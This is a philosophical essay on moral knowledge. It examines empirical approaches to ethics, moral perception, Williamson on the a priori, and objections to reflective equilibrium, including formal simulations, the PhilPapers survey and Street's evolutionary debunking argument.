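
*Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (Clarke-Doane 2026), a response to Williamson's recent book on value, returns to Hume's point about motivation. Clarke-Doane argues that even if people knew what they ought to do, they could still ask whether to consult that knowledge when deciding what to do. Only philosophers who treat the question of what I ought to do and the question of what to do as the same question avoid this problem, because settling what to do ends in an intention. Most people who know they ought to stay with the dog would feel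 that nothing was left to settle, but that may be because they already care about doing what they ought to do, as Hume would have said.

### Empirical methods

Other critics of pure reflection think that moral knowledge is possible but requires investigating the world. The American philosopher Richard Brandt doubted that confident moral judgments have any initial credibility, so he looked for a method that didn't rely on them. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he proposed testing desires by what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments, without moral language or pressure from anyone. A desire is rational if it would survive this process.

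For example, a man bitten by a dog as a child may still want to avoid all dogs. The desire might fade if he often reminded himself, when a dog came near, that very few dogs bite. Brandt then asked what moral code people with only rational desires would support for a society in which they expected to spend their lives, which psychologists could find out, at least in principle.

Psychologists could tell us which desires would survive, but not why those desires should have any authority. Suppose a surgeon would lose the will to operate if she vividly pictured every cut beforehand. Few people would conclude that her desire to operate was irrational. We seem to need a value judgment to tell when vivid facts improve a person's desires and when they merely upset her. Brandt could reply that he was proposing a clearer replacement for the ordinary word "rational", not describing how people use it.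 But then accepting his proposal means accepting advice about which desires to act on.

He makes another value judgment when he moves from one person's desires to a code for everybody. Someone may know exactly what he wants and still ask why he should live by rules that other people would support. And if people's desires still differed enough after the therapy, they would support different codes.

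The American philosopher Richard Boyd compares ethics with the study of natural kinds such as water. People learned that water is H2O through chemistry, not by thinking about the meaning of "water". The word already referred to H2O before anyone knew any chemistry, because H2O caused people to use the word as they did. Boyd thinks "good" similarly refers to a cluster of things that meet human needs and tend to support each other, such as friendship, cooperation and control over one's own life. On his view, people have to learn from experience which things belong in the cluster and what holds it together.

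On this theory, Moore's open question is no more an obstacle in ethics than it was in chemistry. McPherson (2012) reports in *Unifying Moral Methodology* that Boyd takes his theory to imply an empirical approach to moral knowledge, and that the method suited to it is roughly that of the human sciences. Russ Shafer-Landau, who thinks moral facts aren't natural facts, concludes that some basic moral principles are synthetic and a priori. McPherson argues from such cases that philosophers should study the nature of moral facts and the content of morality together. If he is right, we can't decide how much reflection can achieve in ethics without some view of what moral facts would be.

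Boyd's account starts from moral premises. He thinks that inquiry can succeed in ethics, as in science, only if people's initial beliefs are close enough to the truth for further evidence to improve them. This describes science fairly well, since a badly wrong theory will usually make predictions that fail. In ethics, researchers can show that friendship makes people healthier, but they have to assume that better health is the sort of thing that makes friendship good.

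The comparison to water also has a problem. In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons imagined a planet whose inhabitants use "good" to guide their choices and settle disputes, as we do, but whose use of the word is caused by different properties. If Boyd were right, we and they would be talking about different things, like people who use "water" for different liquids. Yet if they called something good that we called bad, we would seem to disagree.

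Elizabeth Anderson thinks people can test moral principles by living according to them. She takes the idea of "experiments in living" from John Stuart Mill. In a 1991 paper, she used Mill's own life as an example. Mill was brought up on Jeremy Bentham's theory that pleasure is the only good and that pleasures differ only in amount. At twenty he fell into a depression that the theory had not led him to expect and could not help him understand. He recovered partly by reading poetry, and later argued that some pleasures are better in kind than others.

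In a 2014 lecture on Britain's abolition of slavery, Anderson argued that power biases people's moral reasoning in their own favour. Slaveholders were unlikely to correct their views by thinking harder about them. It took protest and resistance, including by enslaved people, to make others notice what was wrong.

Still, somebody has to judge whether an experiment has succeeded. After emancipation, a planter might have looked at falling sugar exports and called it a failure, while the people he had enslaved called it a success. Anderson doesn't claim to avoid such judgments. She thinks people can discover that a way of life is unbearable without deducing it from a theory, and that those who have to live by a principle should have a say in assessing it. The second claim is a moral principle that a planter would have rejected.

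The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related worry about pragmatic naturalism, which treats moral knowledge mainly as knowing how to live well together by solving problems as they arise. The view may leave out the kind of moral truth that knowledge requires, since a society might settle its conflicts smoothly by teaching some of its members not to expect much.

So none of these methods gets moral conclusions from observation alone, but they can show people things that reflection would probably miss. When Bentham's theory made Mill miserable, for example, he learned something about it that years of thinking had not shown him.

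### Seeing and feeling that something is wrong

If experience could directly present things as good or bad, we would not need to add a value judgment afterwards. Harman's example of young people torturing a cat seems to show that it can. In the original 1977 version, you come round a corner as they set the cat on fire. Harman wrote that you don't need to figure anything out, because "you can see that it is wrong".

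Most people would describe Harman's case this way, but Chudnoff points out that a belief can come to you at once and still rest partly on background knowledge, as Sarah McGrath explained in 2004. You can see at a glance that your neighbour is at the door, but only because you already know what she looks like. Harman's case therefore doesn't establish that perception alone justifies any moral belief.

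Some philosophers make the stronger claim that an act can look wrong to you, much as a street can look wet, and that you can take this at face value too. Chudnoff objects that this is plausible only for simpler perceptions. When you see a red traffic light, you are aware of what makes it true that there is a red light. But whether you ought to brake depends partly on the traffic laws, which you can't see. Whether the young people are doing wrong likewise depends on things you can't see, such as whether they are making a film, and perhaps on what the correct moral principles are.

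Williamson would say that this sets too high a standard for seeing. A chess expert can see that Black is winning, although the rules of chess aren't visible on the board, and a boxer can see that his opponent is tiring. Similarly, a morally competent person can see that a kick was wrong as well as deliberate. This is a good defence of moral perception, but the expert's perception depends on years of chess, so the example doesn't show that perception alone can supply moral knowledge.

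In 2019 McGrath defended a more modest role for perception, in which it supplies non-moral evidence that changes how probable a moral claim is. When you learn *e*, your new confidence in a claim W should equal your old confidence in W on the supposition that *e* is true, or Pr(W | *e*). Before you turn the corner, you might think there is a 2 per cent chance that the young people are doing something wrong, but a 99 per cent chance if they are burning a cat for fun. When you see that they are, your confidence should rise to 99 per cent.

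You learned about the cat by looking, but you already had the figure of 99 per cent. Someone who saw the same thing but started with a figure of 10 per cent would end up at 10 per cent. Experience, such as hearing what other people told you, could have shaped your earlier figure too, but then the same question arises about how you knew what to make of that experience. Chudnoff suggests that the prospects for this kind of view depend on whether people can infer moral conclusions from non-moral premises, although McGrath has resisted this reasoning.

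Emotions face a different difficulty. The philosopher Michael Brady discusses a person who wakes up the morning after a party feeling guilty about how he behaved. He can't think of any particular reason to distrust the feeling, but instead of concluding that he behaved badly, he tries to remember what he did to find out whether he has anything to feel guilty about. His guilt seems to start an inquiry, whereas it would be strange to respond to a red traffic light by looking for reasons to think it was red, because seeing the light settles the question.

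One reply is that the man is asking whether to go on feeling guilty about that sort of behaviour, not whether his guilt was justified in the first place. Chudnoff thinks this doesn't help, because the guilt still hasn't justified the man in believing that he behaved badly. Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni give emotions the more modest role of guiding people in gathering and fitting together relevant information. That suits the example well, since without the guilt the man might never have tried to remember. But the information he finds will count against him only if he has some idea of what bad behaviour is.

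### Crimson and *Who's Who*

Defenders of reflection may think this shows they were right that experience must be combined with principles people know a priori. On their view, you see young people burning a cat for fun, you already know that burning cats for fun is wrong, and you conclude that what they are doing is wrong.

Williamson thinks this gets the order of explanation backwards. Like Sparks, he thinks the principles people could state tend to have exceptions. For example, it would not have been wrong to poison Hitler in 1939. He adds that the natural way to check a principle is to imagine an act of the kind it describes and judge whether the act is wrong, which takes the same skill as judging an actual act. So principles can't explain the skill, though people can use them to correct it once they have worked some out.

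This is part of a more general argument that the distinction between a priori and a posteriori knowledge is shallow. Williamson compares two claims:

- All crimson things are red.
- All recent volumes of *Who's Who* are red.

The first claim looks a priori and the second a posteriori. Norman has learned the words "crimson" and "red" separately, by seeing examples and being corrected. When asked about the first claim, he imagines something crimson, judges that it is red, and accepts the claim. He has also become good at recognizing volumes of *Who's Who*, the British reference book about prominent people. When asked about the second claim, he imagines a recent volume without recalling any particular one, judges that it is red, and accepts that claim too.

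Norman did almost exactly the same thing both times. In each case, experience taught him what the words mean and also trained the skill he used, but he didn't consult it as evidence. If one belief is a clear example of a priori knowledge and the other of a posteriori knowledge, the distinction doesn't seem to mark an important difference in how people know things.

Boghossian (2020), in *Do We Have Reason to Doubt the Importance of the Distinction*, denies that Norman could learn the colour of all the volumes of *Who's Who* just by imagining one. If he imagined a red Volkswagen Beetle, he couldn't conclude that all Beetles are red. If he remembered that all the taxis he saw in London were the same dark colour but had forgotten which, he couldn't find out by imagining a taxi. He would need reason to believe that the volumes have a typical colour and that the one he imagines is representative.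 He could get that reason only from experience, probably by calling up a general memory of how the books look.

Norman needs similar background beliefs about crimson, but Boghossian thinks people typically have a priori justification for those, so the two cases differ after all. Boghossian also suspects that Williamson, like Peacocke, assumes a reliable source is enough to justify a belief.

The objection about *Who's Who* is persuasive. The account of crimson is less satisfying. Someone who already knows that all shades of crimson belong to a single broader colour, and that the shade he is imagining is typical in this respect, has little left to learn by imagining it. Boghossian needs to explain how Norman knows those things, but he admits that philosophers aren't sure how a priori knowledge works. He also concedes that nobody has found a principle that sorts experiences correctly, and instead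 lists the senses, introspection and memories that supply new evidence as things a priori justification doesn't depend on.

In *Is the A Priori/A Posteriori Distinction Superficial?* (2024), Williamson gives an example that doesn't depend on Norman. A mathematician writes down a long proof at night and checks it line by line in the morning. She sees, for instance, that one step goes from "if A, then C" and "A" to "C". She is recognizing a pattern on paper, much as a chess player recognizes a position, even though checking a proof is supposed to be a model of a priori knowledge. She could do some of the checking with her eyes shut, by imagining the lines, but she would be using the same skill. Boghossian replies that experience and memory can help a person follow a proof without being part of what justifies the conclusion.

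The same dispute arises in ethics. Boghossian gives as an example of an a priori claim that it is wrong to throw a heavy man off a bridge to save five people from a trolley, and as an example of an a posteriori claim that every society considers this wrong. The two claims plainly differ in some way, since you would have to find out about other societies to check the second. Williamson can accept this and still say that your verdict on the man on the bridge depends on a skill that experience has trained. If so, "reflection alone" isn't a separate source of moral knowledge. When you imagine leaving the dog and judge that it would be wrong, you draw on the promises you have seen people keep and break, and on what others have told you about them.

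This wouldn't make Hume or Ayer right. Williamson thinks that people have plenty of moral knowledge, and he denies being an empiricist, since a person's judgments may depend heavily on inborn features of the mind as well as on experience. But neither side could defend a moral judgment just by saying that it came from reason or from experience. What matters is whether the person was trained well, and poor training is easier to detect in some subjects than in others. A chess player who misjudges positions will lose games, but someone brought up to think slavery is natural might go his whole life without anything suggesting to him that he was wrong.

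## Whether the starting points make the outcome arbitrary

Someone raised to believe that slavery is natural can reflect on morality as carefully as anyone else and end up with a coherent set of views that includes a defence of slavery. If reflecting in the same way would have led him to condemn slavery after a different upbringing, it seems arbitrary to call either result justified.

Intuitionists face a version of this worry, but it applies most directly to reflective equilibrium, because people who use that method start from whatever they already believe. The worry is that fitting beliefs together may do nothing to justify them if they had no support to begin with, and that careful people who start in different places may end up far apart.

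### Conviction and credibility

When a principle conflicts with a judgment, people who seek reflective equilibrium usually give up whichever they are less sure of. Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that how sure a person is of a claim may have nothing to do with how much reason there is to believe it. In a passage Knight quotes, he complained that nobody had given a reason to think that "initial credence levels, for a person, correspond to credibilities". A set of beliefs can be consistent without being true, just as a story with no contradictions can still be fiction.

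In some subjects, people can check whether confidence is a good guide. If it rains on nine out of ten days when a forecaster says she is 90 per cent sure of rain, her confidence is good evidence about the weather. Nobody can compile a similar record for moral convictions without already knowing which of them were right.

Scanlon replies that critics like Brandt pay too much attention to the starting judgments and too little to what people do with them. Knight adds that someone who has followed the method typically has a more credible view than someone whose opinions contradict each other and cover only a few cases. That is plausible, but perhaps only because we assume the opinions were already some guide to the truth. An astrologer who removed every contradiction from her beliefs about the planets would not make better predictions.

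### Bill, who believes in killing at random

Kelly and McGrath (2010) made the objection more vivid by imagining someone convinced that people are morally required to kill at random now and then. Yuri Cath (2016), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, calls him Bill. Bill is calm, knows all the non-moral facts, has nothing to gain and never wavers, so his conviction meets Rawls's conditions for a considered judgment. It seems he could follow the method perfectly and still end up believing in random killing. Kelly and McGrath think this belief would obviously be unreasonable, so reaching equilibrium can't be enough to make a belief reasonable.

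The problem may be easy to miss because defenders of the method tend to illustrate it with "our" considered judgments, such as that slavery is unjust. Readers agree that this is a good starting point, but they may agree because they think they *know* slavery is unjust. To find out whether being a considered judgment is what makes it a good starting point, we should look at other people's considered judgments, especially ones we find perverse.

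One reply is that any method gives bad results when the person using it refuses to revise a belief. Knight compares Bill to a scientist with an unshakeable commitment to creationism, whose findings are unreasonable even though he seems to follow scientific procedure. But a scientist who lets nothing count against creationism has arguably stopped following the procedure, and it is harder to say which rule Bill has broken.

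Cath replies that Bill's other beliefs matter. If he is as much like us as possible, he also believes that people have a right to life, that it is wrong to hurt strangers for no reason, and that the man next door has done nothing to deserve being shot. His belief in random killing conflicts with all of these, so he should soon give it up.

If Bill has many other perverse beliefs, or is far more certain about random killing than about anything else, he may keep the belief, but Cath thinks it is no longer obvious that this would be unreasonable. Kelly and McGrath give no argument that it would be. Our sense that Bill must be unreasonable may come from our own excellent reasons for rejecting random killing, which he doesn't have.

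The first half of Cath's reply is convincing and probably applies to anyone we are likely to meet. The second half has the same problem as Huemer's view of the consistent neo-Nazi, since it allows that a person could be justified in believing something monstrous. Scanlon can avoid that problem because he doesn't claim that everyone who conscientiously reaches equilibrium is justified. But he then has to say what we have, other than equilibrium, that Bill lacks.

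Kelly and McGrath suggest that people should start only from judgments they are already justified in holding. Cath doubts that this would exclude Bill, because on most accounts a justified belief can be false, so Bill's starting belief might be justified. Requiring people to start from knowledge would exclude him, since nobody can know something false. But the objection would then be only that the method doesn't guarantee truth, which Kelly and McGrath themselves consider a poor objection. Scientists who happened to find only misleading evidence would also reach false conclusions, and that is no reason to give up science.

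### Agreement between witnesses

Whether coherence can justify beliefs that had no support is partly a question about probability. Suppose one of ten suspects committed a crime and each is equally likely to be guilty, so the probability that Smith, one of the suspects, did it is 0.1. Two witnesses who have never spoken to each other both name Smith.

If the witnesses are guessing, each of them names the real culprit one time in ten. Their agreement is then a coincidence, and the probability that Smith is guilty stays at 0.1. Now suppose that each witness names the culprit with probability 0.2 and that their mistakes are spread evenly over the nine innocent suspects. The calculation for two witnesses goes as follows:

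1. If Smith is guilty, the probability that both name him is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.
2. If a particular other suspect is guilty, each witness names Smith with probability 0.8 ÷ 9, or about 0.089. The probability that both do is about 0.0079.
3. There are nine other suspects, so these possibilities add up to about 0.071.
4. All ten suspects were equally likely at the start, so the probability that Smith is guilty is 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.071), which is 0.36.

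The same method gives the figures for other witnesses:

| How often each witness names the culprit | After one witness | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 (guessing) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |

Coherence amplifies whatever credibility testimonies already have, but doesn't create any. If several witnesses who are only slightly better than guessing agree that Smith is guilty, together they can make a fairly strong case. Agreement among witnesses who are merely guessing isn't evidence, however many of them there are. And if the witnesses do worse than guessing, perhaps because they dislike Smith, their agreement makes it less likely that he is guilty.

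Erik Olsson has proved general results of this kind. In the simplest case, if a testimony on its own doesn't affect the probability that Smith is guilty, a witness is just as likely to give it whether or not Smith is guilty. If two such testimonies are independent, the pair is also just as likely either way, so hearing both can't be evidence of his guilt.

Coherentists can question the assumption of independence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that both witnesses saw the crime and will tell the truth, and a 90% chance that both are shielding the culprit and will each name an innocent person at random. Each witness names the culprit only 10% of the time, so if one witness names Smith, the probability that Smith is guilty stays at 10%. But if both name Smith, it rises to 50%, because honest witnesses always agree and lying ones rarely do.

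So agreement can sometimes support a claim that neither testimony supports by itself. But to use this in ethics, a coherentist has to assume that there is a real chance our moral judgments have a common, reliable source, and that they would be unlikely to agree without one. Brandt could fairly ask for reasons to believe both assumptions. The second is especially doubtful, since people brought up with the same prejudice will agree about it.

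### A little credibility to start with

Results like these push defenders of reflective equilibrium towards weak foundationalism. Cath takes the distinction between weaker and stronger versions of foundationalism from the American philosopher Laurence BonJour. Strong foundationalists look for basic beliefs that are certain or beyond correction. That doesn't suit reflective equilibrium, in which any belief can be revised. Moderate foundationalists think basic beliefs may be mistaken but can still justify other beliefs without help from coherence. Weak foundationalists think basic beliefs have too little justification to do this until coherence adds more.

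The American philosopher William Lycan holds something close to the weak view, although he calls himself a coherentist. He thinks that if a claim seems true to you, that alone gives you a tiny amount of justification for believing it, but the belief can help justify others only if the rest of your beliefs support it. Such a belief is like the witness who is right one time in five. That witness's testimony wouldn't be enough to convict Smith, but if five such witnesses named him independently, the probability of his guilt would be above 0.86.

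This seems to me the best version of the method, because it explains why a person needs some starting judgments and why none of them has to be certain. But its defenders still need to explain where the initial credibility comes from. Lycan gives some credibility to every claim that seems true to anyone, including Bill's belief about killing. A defender who wants to give Bill's belief none has to explain what is wrong with it, just as an intuitionist would have to explain what is wrong with the neo-Nazi's intuition.

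Kelly and McGrath think that this would become the most interesting part of the theory, and that the result may not deserve the name "reflective equilibrium". They also expect it to revive the need for a mysterious faculty that picks out reasonable starting points. Cath sees no reason to accept any of this. Lycan's principle mentions no special faculty, and coherence may still provide most of the justification. The witness example suggests that each side is partly right. Most of the rise from 0.1 to 0.86 comes from adding more witnesses who agree, but it depends on each witness being better than a guesser.

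### Why moral judgments are not independent witnesses

Even if each of your moral judgments has some credibility, their agreement adds less than the figures for the witnesses suggest. Suppose there is an even chance that the second witness just repeats what the first one said. Their agreement then raises the probability that Smith is guilty from 0.2 to about 0.22, instead of 0.36. If the second witness always repeats the first, the probability stays at 0.2.

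Your judgment that you ought to keep a promise to a friend is not very independent of your judgment that you ought to keep one to a stranger. You probably learned both from the same parents. If your parents were wrong about promises, both judgments could be wrong for the same reason.

The method makes this worse. Oona rewrote her beliefs about hard work, taxes and poverty until they fitted the Rawlsian principle. A court would forbid witnesses to meet before the trial and change their statements until they matched, and doing so would give the jury no more evidence. Oona's finished view may well be better than the one she began with, since she had reasons for the changes. But because she revised her beliefs to make them fit, she can't treat the fit as further evidence that they are true.

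Some features of the method reduce the problem. Rawls's early rule excluded verdicts that a judge reached by applying a principle, so a principle could not be supported by verdicts derived from it. Daniels wanted background theories to have support of their own. Elgin's idea that starting beliefs should keep some priority also helps, because a person held them before trying to make everything fit. A person can also look for agreement with people from very different backgrounds, whose judgments are less likely to share a source. None of this makes moral judgments fully independent, so coherence among them probably supports them less than it first appears to.

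### Starting from your own beliefs

The philosopher Stephen Stich also objected that the method is self-centred, because it lets people treat their own intuitions, or their culture's, as a guide to the truth without treating anyone else's the same way. If you and a stranger have opposite intuitions about promises, it seems arbitrary for you to base your ethics on yours.

Cath thinks this misdescribes what people start from. You start with the claim that promises are binding, because that is how things seem to you. You don't infer it from the premise "I have the intuition that promises are binding." If you did, it would be hard to explain why the premise "the stranger has the intuition that they aren't" should count for less. Cath asks what anyone could start from other than how things seem to them. To use the stranger's intuition, you have to form a belief about what it is and then decide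 what to make of it.

This answers the complaint about where people begin, but it doesn't show that they can ignore the stranger. Once you learn that she disagrees, you have to fit that fact in with everything else you believe, along with any reason you have to think she is as good a judge as you are. Sidgwick thought that disagreeing with someone equally trustworthy should leave you neutral, at least for a time. How often people would face such disagreements depends on where careful reflection leads them.

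### A formal model

Philosophers argued about this for decades without a precise enough version of the method to test. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, supplied one that a computer can run. In their model, a topic is a fixed list of sentences and their negations, together with valid arguments that connect them. A person has commitments, which are the sentences she accepts, and a theory, which is a set of principles from the same list. The model scores each combination of theory and commitments on three aims:

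- Account: the commitments match what the theory implies. The score falls if the theory contradicts or fails to imply a commitment, or implies something that the person doesn't accept.
- Systematicity: the theory has few principles and implies a great deal.
- Faithfulness: the person keeps her starting commitments. The score falls if she denies or drops any of them, but not if she adds new ones.

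The total score is a weighted sum, Z = α<sub>A</sub>A + α<sub>S</sub>S + α<sub>F</sub>F, where A, S and F are the scores for the three aims and the weights add up to 1. The person first picks the theory that gives the highest total with her current commitments. She then picks the commitments that give the highest total with that theory, and alternates between the two steps until neither the theory nor the commitments change. She is in full equilibrium if no other combination of theory and commitments would score higher and her theory implies exactly what she is committed to.

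One worked example has two principles, P and Q, and five judgments, here called a to e. P implies a, b and c, and rules out d. Q implies c, d and e, and rules out b. The person starts by accepting all five judgments. The weights are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.1 for faithfulness.

In the simulation, she first adopts Q and adds judgment a as a second principle, since Q doesn't imply it. She rejects b, which conflicts with Q. She then finds that Q alone would make a simpler theory, so she stops treating a as a principle, and finally drops it as a judgment too. She ends with Q, c, d and e. But she could just as well have ended with P, a, b and c, which has the same score. The program chooses between tied options at random. So two people could start with the same judgments and priorities, follow the method correctly, and disagree about both b and d.

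Ties like this are easy to break. If the person starts by rejecting d instead of accepting it, the best outcome is always the one with P. Beisbart and colleagues also tried 500 random sets of starting commitments with these principles. In 95 per cent of cases, the process stopped at a state with the highest possible score, and three quarters of those states were full equilibria.

The choice of weights is harder to settle. The more weight a person gives to faithfulness, the more her starting point determines where she ends up. Beisbart and colleagues consider whether certain weights are part of the method, whether the weights depend on the topic, or whether each person may choose her own. They admit that the last option could make the method seem quite arbitrary.

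Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, compared the original model with three variants and found that the results depended heavily on details such as the weights and the number of sentences. They couldn't draw any general conclusion about how well the models perform. They also proved that in the two variants with simpler, linear scoring, the best outcome never involves giving up a starting commitment if faithfulness has even slightly more weight than account. If account has more weight, the best outcome in those variants always has a theory that fits the commitments exactly. A small change in the weights can therefore decide whether a person like Bill has any reason to reconsider.

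### How often the outcomes agree

Larger simulations of the original model show how often different starting points lead to the same outcome. A program generated 13,000 random topics with seven sentences each, not counting negations, and gave each topic two random sets of starting commitments. The weights were 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.1 for faithfulness, a combination that often leads to full equilibrium.

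About half of the 26,000 starting sets led to at least one full equilibrium. Of these, 77 per cent led to only one, so a person's starting set usually determined her outcome. Two people with different starting sets reached the same outcome much less often. Of the 2,444 topics on which each of the two starting sets led to exactly one full equilibrium, both sets led to the same one in only 27 per cent.

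Two people's views can differ and still be compatible, as when one person has no opinion on a question that the other answers. By this looser standard, the process helped, raising the share of compatible pairs from 7 per cent to 31 per cent. Most pairs that began compatible stayed that way, and about a quarter of the incompatible ones became compatible.

Another set of simulations tested the charge that anything goes. For each of 30 topics, it tried all 2,186 possible sets of starting commitments. On a typical topic, about 870 of these led to a full equilibrium, but they produced only about 22 different equilibria. So the process rules out most combinations of views. Yet on every topic, each sentence appeared in at least one equilibrium, and its negation appeared in at least one other. If one of the sentences had been "slavery is unjust", some starting point would have led to accepting it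 and another to denying it.

It is hard to know what these figures imply about real people. The sentences had no content and the starting commitments were random, whereas people share many moral views before they begin to reflect. This suggests they would agree more often than the simulated people did. On the other hand, a reconstruction of one well-known article about trolley cases needed 25 sentences, and a longer list leaves more room for ties. The simulated people also never talked to each other.

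The agreement that did emerge seems to come largely from the preference for simple theories that explain a lot. Few theories do this, so people who share the preference have fewer to choose from. This eases the worry about arbitrariness, but it doesn't make the outcome much more reliable. If the truth about morality is as complicated as Ross thought, a shared preference for simplicity could lead everyone away from it.

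*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter 2023) reached a more pessimistic result with a different model, in which people consider cases one at a time. Suppose you think we should maximize average well-being, and someone argues that eugenics would do so, but your intuition is that eugenics is wrong. You could ignore the intuition, set the case aside for later, change the principle, or decide that this case is too unlike the others for the principle to cover it. The method allows all four, and each may affect how you respond to the next case.

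Baumgaertner and Lassiter found it surprisingly difficult to get a whole community to converge on a small number of equilibria. People in their model could diverge even when they started with the same rules, shared intuitions about cases and resolved conflicts in similar ways. The model also guarantees that each person reaches an equilibrium, which real life does not. They conclude that when real communities do agree, it is probably because their members influence one another. If so, agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, just as matching testimony is weaker evidence when the witnesses have talked before the trial.

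### How philosophers divide

Professional philosophers are probably the closest we have to a large group of people who have done this kind of reflection. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked philosophers, mostly in English-speaking countries, which approach to ethics they accepted or leaned towards. About 37 per cent chose virtue ethics, which starts from what a person of good character would do. About 32 per cent chose deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong even if they have the best results, and 31 per cent chose consequentialism, which holds that only results ultimately matter. Respondents could choose more than one.

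They agreed somewhat more about some cases. Asked about a runaway trolley, 63 per cent would switch it onto a track where it would kill one person instead of five, and 13 per cent would not. When saving the five meant pushing a man off a footbridge, 56 per cent would not push him and 22 per cent would. So people can often agree about what to do while disagreeing about why, which is a slight problem for those who value the method mainly as a way to understand morality.

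The survey doesn't show that careful reflection leads to three different positions. Many of the respondents work on logic or the history of philosophy and may never have tried to bring their moral views into equilibrium. Philosophers also learn from each other, and a department may be full of consequentialists because of who hired whom. But these differences probably wouldn't disappear if everyone thought a bit harder.

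### What lasting disagreement would show

Rawls suggested in 1974 that if people who had reached wide reflective equilibrium still disagreed, there would be no objective moral truths. This conclusion seems too strong. Two historians may study the same archives with equal care and still disagree about who started a war, but nobody infers that there is no fact about who started it. They may disagree because the documents that would have settled the question burned.

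Cath likewise finds it hard to see how moral disagreement counts against realism, and doubts that any plausible method would bring everyone to the same moral views. As Kelly and McGrath point out, scientists who follow a good method can still reach false conclusions if their evidence is misleading. Similarly, a good method in ethics could lead some people to false conclusions and others to true ones. People would then reach different equilibria because they start from different judgments, and one of those equilibria could still be correct. Disagreement threatens Michael Smith's view more directly, because his view depends on convergence.

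When you and someone else reach different views, Scanlon recommends looking for where your reasoning diverged. You may have started with different judgments, considered different principles, or made different revisions. At each point, you can ask whether you made the better decision or should now change your mind. If you can't fault either person's decisions, you may conclude that the two views are equally justified. Knight reports that Scanlon considers this a kind of pluralism, not relativism, because "these views are equally justified" is no less objective a verdict than "this one is better justified".

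That is a fair reply to the charge of relativism, but it should still make a realist uncomfortable, because two contradictory views can't both be true, even if they are equally justified. Suppose, to simplify, that each philosopher in the survey had chosen just one approach, that the three approaches exclude each other, and that everyone had reached equilibrium. Then at most 37 per cent of them, those who chose virtue ethics, would be right. Someone choosing at random would be right a third of the time, so careful reflection would be hardly more reliable than guessing on that question.

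You can resist this conclusion if you have some reason to think that those who disagree with you went wrong. You have such a reason in Bill's case, since nearly everything else you believe counts against random killing. A consequentialist has less reason to think this of a colleague who has read the same books, accepts most of the same judgments about cases, and thinks the consequentialist gave up the wrong belief.

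## Whether the origins of moral beliefs make reflection unreliable

Suppose the consequentialist won over every one of these colleagues, so that careful reflection led everybody to the same moral view. They could all still be wrong if the beliefs they started from had nothing to do with what is right. Kauppinen and Hirvelä set out this worry as an argument they call "Garbage In, Garbage Out", which in slightly plainer words is this:

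1. What people believe in reflective equilibrium depends heavily on the moral intuitions they start with.
2. Many factors that have nothing to do with moral truth influence all of those intuitions, or a certain class of them.
3. If the beliefs that a process produces depend on factors that have nothing to do with the truth about their subject, those beliefs aren't justified.
4. So the beliefs that people reach through reflective equilibrium aren't justified.

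Step 3 is too strong as it stands. Whether a woman believes in evolution may depend on which school was nearest to her childhood home. The school's location has nothing to do with the history of life, but her belief is justified if the school taught her the evidence. The step is more plausible if it means that a belief isn't justified when it could be true only by luck. The argument then depends mostly on step 2, and on whether the influences on our moral beliefs are so bad that those beliefs could be true only by luck.

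Peter Singer defended something like step 2 in the same 1974 article in which he proposed starting again from nearly self-evident principles. He asked why we shouldn't assume that our particular moral judgments come from abandoned religions, warped ideas about sex and the body, or customs that once helped a group survive. For instance, someone who thinks cremation is wrong may have inherited this view from a religion whose other teachings she rejects.

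Singer raised a question without presenting evidence. Later critics have drawn evidence from experiments in which irrelevant details sway people's judgments, and from the theory of evolution. The evolutionary argument goes further, challenging nearly all moral beliefs at once.

### Street's dilemma

Street begins with judgments that people make almost everywhere, for example that we owe more to our own children than to strangers and that we should return favours. People could instead have thought that someone's kindness was a reason to harm him, or that the survival of their children counted for nothing, but creatures with such values would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem to feel that they should help those that have groomed them or shared food with them, which suggests that some of our values are older than our species.

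Street thinks natural selection directly shaped something more basic than moral judgments, an unreflective feeling that a situation calls for a certain response, like the pull a bird may feel to feed its chicks. She doesn't think people inherit the judgments themselves. Whether someone accepts that "one ought to help those who help you" probably depends more on upbringing than on genes. But if the underlying feelings had been different, our considered judgments would have been different too. Male lions often kill cubs that are not their own. If we had evolved as lions did, men might feel that killing their stepchildren was called for, and women might not hold it against them.

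Street says that this history is partly speculative and that her argument depends on its being roughly right. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* casts doubt on the evolutionary hypotheses of both Street and the philosopher Richard Joyce, and finds it unlikely that there is a better one for their purposes. In *Evolutionary hypotheses and moral skepticism*, Isserow argues that we don't yet have the evidence to tell whether our moral beliefs have a history that would discredit them, and that this uncertainty may itself support scepticism. If so, a realist can't answer Street just by pointing out that her history is unproven.

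Street asks realists how moral truths that don't depend on our values are related to the forces that shaped those values.

Suppose the evolutionary pressures that shaped our values have no relation to the moral truths realists believe in. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. You might get there, but only by luck. Creatures could have a huge number of different values, so it would be a great coincidence if the ones that helped our ancestors reproduce were also the correct ones. Realists would have to conclude that most of our moral beliefs are probably mistaken.

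### Why reflection may not correct the error

The natural reply is that people have spent thousands of years criticizing the values they inherited, and that this reflection might correct for the influence of natural selection.

Street agrees that reflection has changed people's values a great deal, but she thinks it has nothing to go on that is independent of the influences that shaped those values. You can assess a value only by relying on other values, at least for the time being. If nearly all the values you began with are mistaken, you are using mistaken values to judge other mistaken values. She compares this to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools.

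Street thinks natural selection explains why people tend to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group. Many people have come to reject this tendency on reflection, presumably because they thought, for example, that an outsider's suffering is as bad as anyone else's. If natural selection also made us care about suffering, and did so without any relation to moral truth, these people have only used one product of selection to reject another. Their views may now be more consistent, but that doesn't show that reflection corrected an evolved bias and brought them closer to the truth.

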